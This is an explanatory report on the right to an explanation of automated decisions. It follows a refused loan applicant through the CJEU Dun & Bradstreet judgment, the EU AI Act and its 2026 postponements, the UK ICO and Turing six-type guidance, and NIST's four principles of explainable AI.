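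She won but still did not get an explanation. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the agency had supplied only limited explanations, and the city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the order. The dispute over enforcement led a Vienna court to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency owed her.

The agency had this duty even though the phone company made the final decision, because producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The Court ruled on this in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the rule applies if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter a contract.

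On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. According to the central ruling, reproduced in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The words "actually applied" and "specific result" rule out the purely global reading, because a brochure about credit scoring does not tell CK what the agency did with her data.

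According to the Court, what an explanation must contain depends on its purpose. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes that purpose as enabling the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. The Court suggested that one way to do this was to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, eight years earlier. They believed the GDPR did not oblige companies to provide it, but proposed that companies could do so anyway.

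The Court found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from giving one. This is stricter than the expert group's approach, which sometimes let an organisation with a black box offer traceability and auditability instead. A company that cannot explain a fully automated decision to the person concerned now has a legal problem, even if it keeps good logs.

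If the lender in the running example operated in the EU, sending the applicant only its scoring formula probably would not satisfy the Court. The lender has the duty to explain, and the formula alone would leave the applicant to work out the reasons. Someone comfortable with algebra could do that, since the formula is much simpler than most. A better letter would say that the lender used income, debt ratio and missed payments, that the missed payment and the debt ratio lowered the score most, and that it would have approved the same application without the missed payment or with an income of £57,500. The letter could say all this without disclosing any of the weights. The lender could still choose a less helpful explanation, since "actually applied" rules out only false ones.

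### What happens to trade secrets

Credit agencies earn money from their scoring methods, so they have a reason to keep them secret. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act helped them by excluding access, as a general rule, where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that such a general rule is incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

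According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the Court requires a company that believes the information includes a trade secret to turn to an authority or court, which balances the competing rights. The company must hand over the supposedly protected material, and the authority or court decides how much of it the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (private) review.

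This partly solves a problem in the Harvard proposal, where an applicant cannot check whether an explanation came from the model that made the decision. A court that has the material can compare the explanation with the model, if it has the expertise or appoints an expert. But the procedure begins only when a company claims secrecy. If a company sends a short, plausible but inaccurate letter and claims no secret, nobody has a particular reason to check it.

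### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a loan officer considers a score along with other evidence and sometimes overrides it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of these cases. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is normally both.

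Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. The applicant receives none of this information, but it matters to them indirectly, because a bank that doesn't understand its software can hardly explain a refusal.

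Article 86 gives a right to the affected person. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an official Commission site, sets these conditions:

- A deployer made a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The right does not cover the systems in point 2 of the annex, which concerns critical infrastructure.
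- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly.
- The person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Someone who meets these conditions can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The requirement to explain the system's role is process-based and new. A bank would have to say whether the score alone determined the decision or was one factor among several. The "main elements" are outcome-based, and the Act does not define them. They could mean the missed payment and the debt ratio, or perhaps only that the bank thought the risk of default was too high.

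BEUC reads the duty broadly and wants deployers to disclose the specific data they used and how they reached the outcome, in enough detail for a consumer to decide whether to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It relies on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment because both laws use the word "meaningful". The argument is plausible, but it comes from a consumer lobby and no EU court has adopted it yet. BEUC also warns that the right could become a formality without official guidelines.

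Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. Someone refused by a fully automated system would therefore use the GDPR. After the SCHUFA case, the same is probably true of many people refused by a human based on a score. The Act may therefore add less in lending than in areas such as recruitment, where a manager might treat an AI ranking as one opinion among several.

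| Provision | Who owes the information | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation making the automated decision, including some credit agencies | The person, on request | The procedure and principles it actually applied to their data |
| AI Act Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The deployer | A system whose output it can interpret, with instructions |
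| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer | The person, on request | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

### How much of this the expert group caused

The Guidelines and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment both connect explanation with the ability to contest a decision. This similarity more likely reflects a common background in European data protection law than the group's influence. Article 15(1)(h) was already law when the group first met, and the judgment interprets the GDPR, so it could be reached without the Guidelines.

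The link to the AI Act is better documented. Recital 27 of the Act cites the 2019 Guidelines and repeats their seven headings, describing transparency in terms of traceability, explainability and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Article 13 resembles the Guidelines' communication element in emphasising a system's capabilities and limitations. The group can reasonably claim some credit for the duties on providers, though legislators substantially changed its voluntary aim by tying it to a list of high-risk uses and backing it with fines.

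Article 86 has a more mixed origin. It looks like a binding version of the group's "suitable explanation", but AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no individual rights or remedies for the people such systems affect. The Commission had also set up the group, so the omission suggests that the Guidelines were not enough on their own to produce a right to an explanation, though they may have made the idea familiar. Others got the right added during the later negotiations, and BEUC says that it had campaigned for it.

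### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions for particular chapters. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

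Article 13 is in Section 2, so a lender's software supplier has until December 2027 to comply with it. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the AI Act Service Desk shows no amendment to it. It has therefore formally applied since the general application date, 2 August 2026.

It is much less certain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators postponed three named sections but not the remedies. The Omnibus justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but a bank can explain a decision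 in a letter without a technical standard.

Article 111(2), as the Omnibus amended it, is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators include deployers, and this limit doesn't cover the Act's prohibitions but does cover Article 86. Read literally, the paragraph exempts every credit-scoring system in use today until at least December 2027. A court might resist that reading because it would leave Article 86 with a starting date but nothing to apply to, though the wording is fairly clear.

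An applicant refused in December 2026 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR. The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. A bank could keep an old scoring system outside the Act for as long as it avoids a significant change to the design. Lenders regularly refit their models to new data, and the Omnibus does not make clear whether refitting counts as a significant change.

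## The UK guidance: six types of explanation for the person affected

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In May 2020 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). The guidance gives organisations detailed practical advice on what to write when they explain a decision, such as a lender's refusal. It covers fully automated decisions and those in which a person weighs an AI system's output along with other information.

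The October 2022 version of *Explaining decisions made with AI* runs to about 140 pages. Part 1 introduces the concepts for compliance teams, Part 2 sets out six tasks for technical teams, and Part 3 describes the roles, policies and records senior managers need. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice*, the idea for the guidance came from an independent review of the UK's AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti in October 2017. The government gave the two organisations the job in April 2018.

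### What the citizens' juries wanted

Before writing their guidance, the ICO and the Turing held industry roundtables and citizens' juries as part of Project ExplAIn. In a citizens' jury, members of the public discuss a policy question at length and then give their views. Hubbard (2019) summarised the results for the ICO in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*. Jurors thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare. In the first two, they wanted reasons so that people could challenge a decision, learn from it and check that it was fair. In healthcare, they cared more about whether a decision was accurate than about why the system had made it. Hubbard gives no vote counts, so the majorities could have been large or narrow.

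The jurors' view of healthcare makes sense for patients, who usually can't change a diagnosis by learning the reasons for it. But it depends on somebody else having checked those reasons. An accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma rule in Lipton's pneumonia model, so a hospital that buys such a system shouldn't be content with an accuracy figure.

Jurors expected an explanation from an AI system only where they would expect one from a person, which is close to the Harvard group's position. Hubbard reports that people at the industry roundtables asked whether AI should meet a higher standard, since humans sometimes misrepresent their reasons to benefit themselves or appease the listener. They were generally confident that they could explain their systems technically, and worried more about cost, trade secrets and people gaming the system. They had no standard way of deciding who within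 a company should be accountable for explanations.

### Four principles

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute ask organisations to be transparent, be accountable, consider context and reflect on impacts. Transparency and accountability are already legal duties under the GDPR, and the guidance extends them to explanations. To be transparent, an organisation should tell people in advance that it will use AI in a decision about them, and afterwards give them a truthful and meaningful explanation. To be accountable, it should make someone responsible for explanations, provide a capable human contact for complaints, and keep evidence of what it told people.

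Considering context means choosing a model and an explanation to suit the setting, because no single approach works everywhere. Reflecting on impacts means asking at the start of a project how the system could harm people, and asking again as the project develops. This last principle is so broad that it is much less usable than the six types of explanation. It includes safeguarding "meaningful human connection" and anticipating effects on the biosphere and future generations, which a lender can hardly cover in a letter about a loan.

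### The six types

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes what each type is for and what an organisation may need to show to support it.

| Type | What the affected person learns | What the organisation may need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Which inputs and interactions mattered most, how they support the result, and how the result applies to this person's circumstances |
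| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review | Who is accountable at each stage, and how an auditor could trace the process |
| Data | What data the system used in the decision, and what data the developers used to train it | How the organisation collected, checked and managed the data |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and how it treated similar people | That the data, the design, the results and the staff's use of the system are fair |
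| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is | How the organisation measures, tests and monitors these properties |
| Impact | What the decision could mean for them and for society | That the organisation considered the effects beforehand and how it will monitor them |

Five of the types can help someone challenge a decision. If the missed payment on the refused applicant's record were a clerical error, the rationale explanation would show that the error affected the decision, and the data explanation would show where the lender got the record. A fairness explanation would help an applicant who suspects discrimination, and a safety and performance explanation would help one who suspects the system is unreliable. All of these applicants would also need the responsibility explanation to know where to send their complaints.

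The fairness type requires the most of an organisation. The organisation should check that its training data represent the people it makes decisions about, look for hidden substitutes for characteristics like race, and train its staff neither to over-rely on the system nor to ignore it. It should also say which formal definition of fairness it chose and why. For an individual decision, the ICO suggests showing whether someone similar but of a different ethnicity or gender would have got the same result. This resembles the Harvard group's race test, except that the organisation runs it on itself.

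The page on safety and performance contains a technical mistake. It gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of how to measure accuracy, but precision is the share of a system's positive results that are correct, so raising it reduces false positives. Sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the system finds, is the measure that tracks false negatives. In cancer screening, where a false negative is a missed tumour, a team that followed the example literally could miss more tumours.

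### Process-based and outcome-based explanation

Each of the six types has two parts. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system. An outcome-based explanation says in everyday language how a particular decision came about, and, if a person was meaningfully involved, how that person used the AI system's output. For the refused loan, the two parts might cover the following:

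| Type | Process-based part | Outcome-based part |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the lender chose a formula that people can read | The missed payment and the debt ratio lowered the score most |
| Responsibility | Which team manages the formula | How to request a human review, and how long it takes |
| Data | Which past loans the lender used to set the weights | The income, debts and missed payment on file, and where each figure came from |
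| Fairness | How the lender tested the formula for bias | Whether a similar applicant of another gender or ethnicity would have got the same answer |
| Safety and performance | How often the formula was wrong in testing | Whether the system worked as intended on the day, and how uncertain its result was |
| Impact | How the lender considered the harm that refusals can do | What the refusal means for the applicant, and what would have led to approval |

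The lender could write the middle column once and send it to everyone, but it has to prepare most of the right-hand column separately for each applicant. Not every type divides evenly between process and outcome. The ICO acknowledges that the responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, all process, and that the information it lists under outcome is really about what to do next. An organisation can't promise that a prediction is accurate for one individual, so the safety and performance explanation mostly describes the system in general.

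The ICO mentions counterfactual explanations under fairness and impact but not under rationale, even though it says that knowing the reasons for a decision can help people change their behaviour. A lender that treated impact as a low priority could therefore give its reasons for refusing a loan without saying what income would have been enough, which is probably what the applicant most wants to know.

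According to the ICO, an explanation serves mainly to justify a result to the person it affects, so it needs both parts. An applicant may understand that a missed payment caused the refusal and still ask why a missed payment should count so heavily, or whether anyone checked that the formula treats people fairly. A list of the main factors doesn't answer those questions, so the lender also has to show that it chose and tested the formula responsibly.

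But an organisation justifying its own decision has a reason to make it look good. The ICO lists "reassurance" and "trust" among the purposes of several types, but an applicant whose record contains an error needs a correction and shouldn't feel reassured. Bordt and colleagues' objection to explanations between opposing parties also applies here, since a lender can pick the true facts that suit it. The requirement to be truthful does rule out false reasons. This makes justification here stricter than in ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification that uses the word for information that would support a decision whether or not the system relied on it.

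The distinction between process and outcome also appears in the US principles by Phillips and colleagues, published a year later.

### From choosing the types to delivering them

Part 2 begins before an organisation has built or bought its system. In Task 1, it chooses which types to prioritise. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute recommend rationale and responsibility in most cases, and suggest choosing the others by considering five things:

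- The domain. Someone who applies for a mortgage will expect reasons that match normal lending practice.
- The impact. A system that sorts patients in intensive care needs a much fuller explanation than one that sorts complaints to a luxury shop.
- The data. People can often change their spending, so they want to know what counted against them. They can't change their genes, and may care more about what a result means and how reliable it is.
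- The urgency. When there is little time to act, people want to know the consequences and whether the system is safe.
- The audience. Experts can use more detail, but the organisation should make sure that the most vulnerable people can understand what it tells them.

In one example, a recruitment model trained on the careers of successful executives may learn to favour applicants from all-male schools, so a rejected candidate should get a fairness explanation as well as the reasons for the decision and someone to contact. The organisation should record why it prioritised these types of explanation and still make the other relevant types available to anyone who wants them.

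Task 2 concerns the data. Age and location are easier to explain than abstract combinations of many variables, so the organisation should keep its inputs in a form people recognise where it can. It should also ask the people who label training data to record their reasons, for example by completing the sentence "this x-ray contains a tumour because…". When the system later finds a tumour in a new image, staff can look up the reasons recorded for the most similar training images. These may help a doctor, but they are the labeller's reasons, and a model can learn from quite different features, as the newsgroup classifier did.

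Organisations can also use PROV, a standard format for recording which data, people and steps led to a decision. It would help a lender trace the wrongly recorded missed payment to its source. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute note that these records can't explain the model itself, so the lender would need another method for that.

In Task 3, the organisation chooses its model. It should consider what its sector expects, how much the decisions affect people, and whether a new, less explainable system is worth the cost of replacing the old one. If it uses social or demographic data, it should consider a more interpretable model. This would clearly apply to lending, and the refused applicant's lender already uses an interpretable model.

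A black box is still acceptable if the organisation has weighed the risks, has the capacity to use it responsibly, and adds "supplementary" tools for post-hoc explanation. These tools must represent the system's behaviour reliably and accurately. The UK position lies between two earlier ones. Rudin would use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, while the EU expert group sometimes accepted documentation where a black box's decisions couldn't be explained. The ICO and the Turing allow black boxes but still expect reasons. An organisation largely judges for itself whether its tools are accurate enough. This is a weakness because organisations with the least interpretable models have the most to gain from a generous judgement.

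Task 4 is to turn the statistical output into reasons a non-expert can follow, using plain text, pictures or a short table. For example, a contribution of −0.8 from missed payments would become "Missed payments lowered the score the most." Task 5 is to train the staff who use the system to understand its limits and treat its output as one piece of evidence. If no staff are involved, the system itself has to produce an explanation that people can understand.

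Task 6 covers how to deliver the explanation. The ICO's *Consider how to build and present your explanation* advises organisations to think about how people would expect to hear about a similar decision made without AI, whether face to face, on paper or online. They may also need to make adjustments for disabled people. To avoid overwhelming people, they can put the priority types of explanation in a first layer and the rest in a second that people can choose to open. They should also decide what to tell people before a decision and what to tell them afterwards.

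### The cancer diagnosis example

The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* follows an imaginary healthcare organisation through all six tasks. The organisation prioritises rationale, impact, responsibility, and safety and performance. It ranks data and fairness lower, though it notes that medical data can raise fairness problems, for example if the training data don't represent all patients. It writes these choices into its information governance policy and collects information about how people labelled the training images, who prepared the data and how the developers measured accuracy.

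The organisation then chooses a neural network, which is opaque because it processes so many features of each image. The network gives the probability that an area on an MRI scan is cancerous. The design team adds two tools, salience mapping and class activation mapping, which show the radiologist the regions of the scan that suggest a malignant tumour. The radiologist passes these results to the oncologist and the rest of the medical team, along with figures on the system's performance and certainty.

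The patient never has to read these figures. A doctor shows the patient the scan with the highlighted area and explains how confident the team is, given the system's record and the other clinical evidence. To prepare for this, the technician and oncologist learn to read error bars and confusion matrices (tables of a system's correct and incorrect results), to question the system's logic, and to plan how they will explain the result's effect on their judgement to the patient.

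The organisation delivers the explanation in two layers:

| Layer | Types of explanation | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rationale, impact, responsibility, safety and performance | A conversation with the clinician, with a printed or emailed copy |
| 2 | Data and fairness | Printed, by email or in an app |

This arrangement fits quite well with what the jurors said about healthcare, since the patient immediately learns how reliable the system is and what the result means. It also gives the patient a person to question. But a highlighted area only shows where the tools found something important. It doesn't show what about that area suggested cancer, and the example includes no test of whether the maps reflect what the network used. The doctors seem to supply much of the explanation from their own knowledge.

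Putting fairness in the second layer is also questionable. If the training scans included few patients from an ethnic group, the accuracy figure in the first layer may be wrong for a patient from that group. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute give what seems better advice in a shorter diagnostic example in their main text, where they say fairness may deserve priority to show that the system performs accurately for different groups.

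### Uptake and burden

A year after publication, the ICO asked 56 organisations that used AI and personal data to make decisions about customers what they thought of the guidance. They included small firms, public bodies and established technology companies. *Reflecting on the first year* (Hackston, 2021) reports that they found the guidance useful and clear, but long. Some thought the detail suited large organisations better than small ones, which may have nobody able to build or maintain an AI system. The ICO responded with a short summary, promised to add case studies, and pointed small firms to its existing support.

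This is good evidence that the guidance was readable, but not that refused applicants or patients got better explanations, because the ICO had asked the organisations that write explanations and not the people who receive them. Evidence from recruitment is less encouraging. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a March 2026 ICO report, which found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement and not adequately telling candidates. Several didn't realise or acknowledge that they were doing this, and employers who don't know they are automating decisions are unlikely to follow the guidance's six tasks for explaining them.

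The burden is heaviest for organisations that buy their systems. A small lender with purchased scoring software remains responsible for its decisions, but it depends on the supplier to tell it how the model works, where the training data came from and how the developers tested for bias. It needs to ask for this information before signing the contract, which is one reason the guidance starts so early. By contrast, a lender that uses a three-line formula can prepare most of the rationale explanation in an afternoon.

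### When process information replaces reasons

An organisation could follow much of this advice and still not tell people why it decided against them. Suppose the lender sent the refused applicant a contact for complaints, a summary of its tests for bias, the formula's error rate and an account of its good intentions. These would cover parts of four of the six types of explanation, but the applicant wouldn't learn that a missed payment had counted against them.

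Some passages in the guidance make this more likely. Discussing whether too much information might create distrust, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggest that the fairness and the safety and performance explanations can reassure people without going deeply into a complicated rationale. They also say that non-experts may find the responsibility explanation more helpful, and that an organisation need not put the rationale in the first layer. A lender whose model is awkward to explain could cite this advice to give the rationale less prominence.

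The guidance also advises against such a reading. It gives priority to rationale in most cases and tells organisations to be fully open about their reasons by default, withholding information only where necessary. A lender that withholds the weights of its formula to protect a trade secret should record why, as should a bank that withholds details of its fraud checks so that criminals can't evade them. Even in fraud detection, a bank should give as much of its reasoning as it can. A letter made up entirely of process information would therefore go against the guidance as a whole, but nothing in the guidance would stop a lender from sending one.

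An early response to the guidance shows how easily an explanation can end up being about process. *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* describes how the consultancy Best Practice AI worked with lawyers and a digital healthcare company to write a public statement about the company's symptom checker. The statement covers, in non-technical language, why the company uses AI, how it designed the system, what data it used and who oversees it. This is useful to a regulator or a cautious customer, but a particular user can't learn from it why the checker advised them to see a doctor. A simple way to check any explanation for this problem is to remove everything that would be the same for every recipient and see whether any reasons remain.

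### The legal position in late 2026

The guidance has no legal force of its own. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute describe it as good practice, not a statutory code. But data protection law is binding, and the ICO can respond to breaches with compulsory audits, orders to stop using personal data, and fines. Hubbard wrote in 2019 that the guidance would inform how the ICO assesses AI systems, so an organisation that kept the recommended records could at least show them to an auditor.

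The 2022 text reads the GDPR generously, treating a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions as implicit in it. The Court of Justice later confirmed this view for the EU. The text also argues that an organisation is unlikely to be acting fairly or transparently if it uses AI to help a person make a decision about someone and gives no explanation in any form. An applicant could therefore expect an explanation when a loan officer considers an AI score before refusing a loan. But this expectation rests on general principles, which leave much more room for argument about what the applicant must be told than a specific right would.

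Parliament has since changed the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, without affecting earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Organisations can now automate significant decisions more freely, though Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules apply when they use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

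According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the new rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person that has legal or similarly significant effects, with no meaningful human involvement. An automatic loan refusal would normally qualify. The Act made it easier for lenders to automate refusals, but they must still give the applicant information about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, treats this information about the decision separately from what organisations must tell people in advance and what they must disclose on request.

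The draft does not appear to have been finalised by mid-November 2026. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator had indicated that a final version would follow in the summer. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. By then the Information Commission had replaced the ICO, taking over on 30 September with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

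According to Arnold & Porter, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The firm doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. If the code says what an explanation must contain, it would give an applicant more to rely on than the present guidance does.

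The 2020 guidance remains in use in the meantime. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that in October the regulator listed the 2020 guidance among the existing guidance it was building on in its work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. A lender can still use the six types to plan its letter, but it should turn to Articles 22A to 22D for its legal duties, because the legal chapter of the October 2022 version describes the old Article 22.

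## NIST's four principles for explainable AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that specialises in measurement. It doesn't supervise lenders or hospitals, and its work on explainable AI contains no advice on how to write to a rejected applicant. Phillips and six colleagues wanted to name the properties of a good explanation so that researchers could learn to measure them. NIST published their draft in August 2020 and the final report, NISTIR 8312, in September 2021.

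NIST defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or its process. For a loan system, the output is the approval or refusal, and the process is the design and workflow behind it, including documentation and data. NIST cites the guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute when describing process. The definition therefore includes much of what Doshi-Velez and Kortz called transparency and separated from explanation.

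### What each principle requires

The first principle, Explanation, requires only that a system deliver or contain evidence or reasons. It sets no standard of quality, so lending software that printed a false reason on every refusal would satisfy it. The principle still lets a tester distinguish a system that gives no explanation from one that gives a bad one.

The second principle, Meaningful, requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. The same explanation can meet this requirement for a loan officer and fail it for an applicant, and a reader's needs change with experience. When NIST announced the draft, Jonathon Phillips used *Star Trek* to illustrate this. A doctor may need only Spock's technical reasons for a treatment, while the patient may prefer to hear from Kirk how it relates to their own life. The word "intended" weakens the principle, because a bank that names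 its loan officers as the intended readers can meet it even if no applicant understands the explanation.

Explanation Accuracy requires that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output, or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system got the answer right. A lender could truthfully explain why it refused someone who would have repaid, or refuse a bad risk and give a reason that played no part in the decision.

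Under the last principle, Knowledge Limits, a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. NIST's example is a program that identifies bird species. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, it should respond that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that instead of naming a species.

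The lender's three-line formula has no such safeguard. Someone who has never borrowed has no missed payments, so the formula treats them the same as someone who has repaid every loan for twenty years. A system that followed the principle would detect the missing credit history and pass the case to a person. It might also pass on cases with scores very close to zero.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says that a system must first have an explanation, and that the other three principles are properties of that explanation. This describes Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy, but it doesn't really describe Knowledge Limits, which concerns whether the system should answer at all. A bird classifier could reliably reject images of apples without ever explaining how it identifies birds. Knowledge Limits still belongs on the list, because a clear and truthful explanation can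 make people more willing to accept an answer that the system should never have given.

### How public comments changed the draft

The draft was more demanding. Its first principle called for evidence or reasons for "all outputs", as quoted in National Law Review's *NIST Publishes Proposed Principles for “Explainable” AI Systems* (2020).

Google (2020) objected in a public comment that NIST seemed to assume that every AI system needs explaining and that every explanation should meet all four principles. People may not care why an app recommended a film they don't want to watch, since they can scroll past it. Google wanted the demands to rise with the risk, so that a system used for loan applications, for example, might have to follow the principles more literally.

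Google also asked NIST to separate explanations from outputs. It may be impossible to explain fully how a deep neural network produced a particular output, but its developer can describe how the system works in general, for example in a model card, a short document about a system's design, limitations, risks and appropriate uses. Google thought that having outside analysts investigate an output after it causes harm could be more useful than building detailed explanations into every product.

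| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final report, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons for all outputs | Evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand it | The intended consumers can understand it |
| Explanation Accuracy | Correctly reflects the process that generated the output | Correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both |
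| Knowledge Limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for *or* with enough confidence | The system operates only in those conditions *and* with enough confidence |

The final report accepts both of Google's main points. Phillips and colleagues now recognise that some AI systems may not need explanations, and they apply the principles only to systems "intended or required to be explainable". They also expect practical needs to determine how the principles are addressed "(or dismissed)". Other comments on the draft were influential too, and helped to inspire a workshop in January 2021, according to NIST's *AI Research* (2020), the agency's page on explainability.

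Exempting film recommendations is sensible, but under the new wording on processes, a lender could satisfy the Explanation principle by publishing a model card, without giving a reason for any refusal. The UK guidance could also allow a similar letter, but it at least tells organisations to prioritise the reasons in most cases. The NIST team doesn't rank the two kinds of explanation.

The one-word change to Knowledge Limits makes the principle much stricter. Under the draft, a bird classifier could have labeled an apple a robin if it was 99% confident, because confidence alone was enough, but the final wording rules this out.

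### Accuracy against intelligibility

Google used GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, to show how the principles can conflict. An explanation that correctly reflected how all those weights interacted to produce one output would be incomprehensible and would take too much computation to generate for every output. A useful explanation would have to simplify or use analogies, and might then fail to meet the Explanation Accuracy principle if it were read literally.

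Phillips and colleagues agree that the two principles pull against each other. They compare the problem to a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student, and differently again to friends and parents. The simpler versions leave out details that would mean nothing to those listeners. Their solution is to let the measure of accuracy vary with who needs the explanation and why.

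NIST's example is an alert from the US National Weather Service: "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The first two words are the explanation and the last two are the instruction. By some measures the explanation isn't very accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. But the alert has to reach a wide audience and get people to act quickly, so a longer explanation could do harm. NIST adds that a little more information might help people who have learned to ignore warnings after too many false alarms.

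The tornado example suggests that "accuracy" covers both completeness and correctness, since the alert is incomplete but contains nothing false. Phillips and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller, who compares a faithful explanation to the courtroom promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Everything in a short explanation can be true even though it leaves things out.

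Two possible letters to the refused applicant show why this matters:

- "The main reason for our decision was a missed payment." This leaves out the debt ratio but is true.
- "We refuse everyone who has missed a payment." This is just as easy to understand, but it is false, as the earlier test of a similar rule showed.

The applicant can't tell which letter is true by reading them. A flexible standard should therefore permit omissions that suit the reader, but not false statements. "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" doesn't make this distinction explicitly, and a lender could use its flexibility to defend either letter.

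Oversimplified explanations can also mislead experts. NIST describes a face examiner who compares two photographs using an algorithm that points out the useful parts of the faces. If the algorithm points to the wrong parts, the examiner may reach the wrong conclusion, and a clear explanation would probably make that mistake more likely.

The conflict grows with the size of the model, which is one of the better arguments for Rudin's preference for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. The lender's formula and the applicant's three figures, for example, fit on half a page, and a loan officer could check the result with a calculator. Phillips and colleagues report Rudin's view and the opposing one without choosing between them.

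### Purpose, style and conversation

Whether an explanation is good also depends on its purpose. A developer may want to find a bug, a regulator may want to check a legal requirement, and an applicant may want to know what to do next. Phillips and colleagues say the purpose should influence the explanation's style, which they divide into three elements.

| Element of style | Options | For the refused loan |
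|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Anything from sparse to extensive | One sentence, or the full calculation with its data |
| Interaction | Declarative, one-way or two-way | A letter, a web page where the applicant can try other figures, or a conversation |
| Format | Visual, verbal or an alert | A bar chart, a written explanation, or a warning light on the loan officer's screen |

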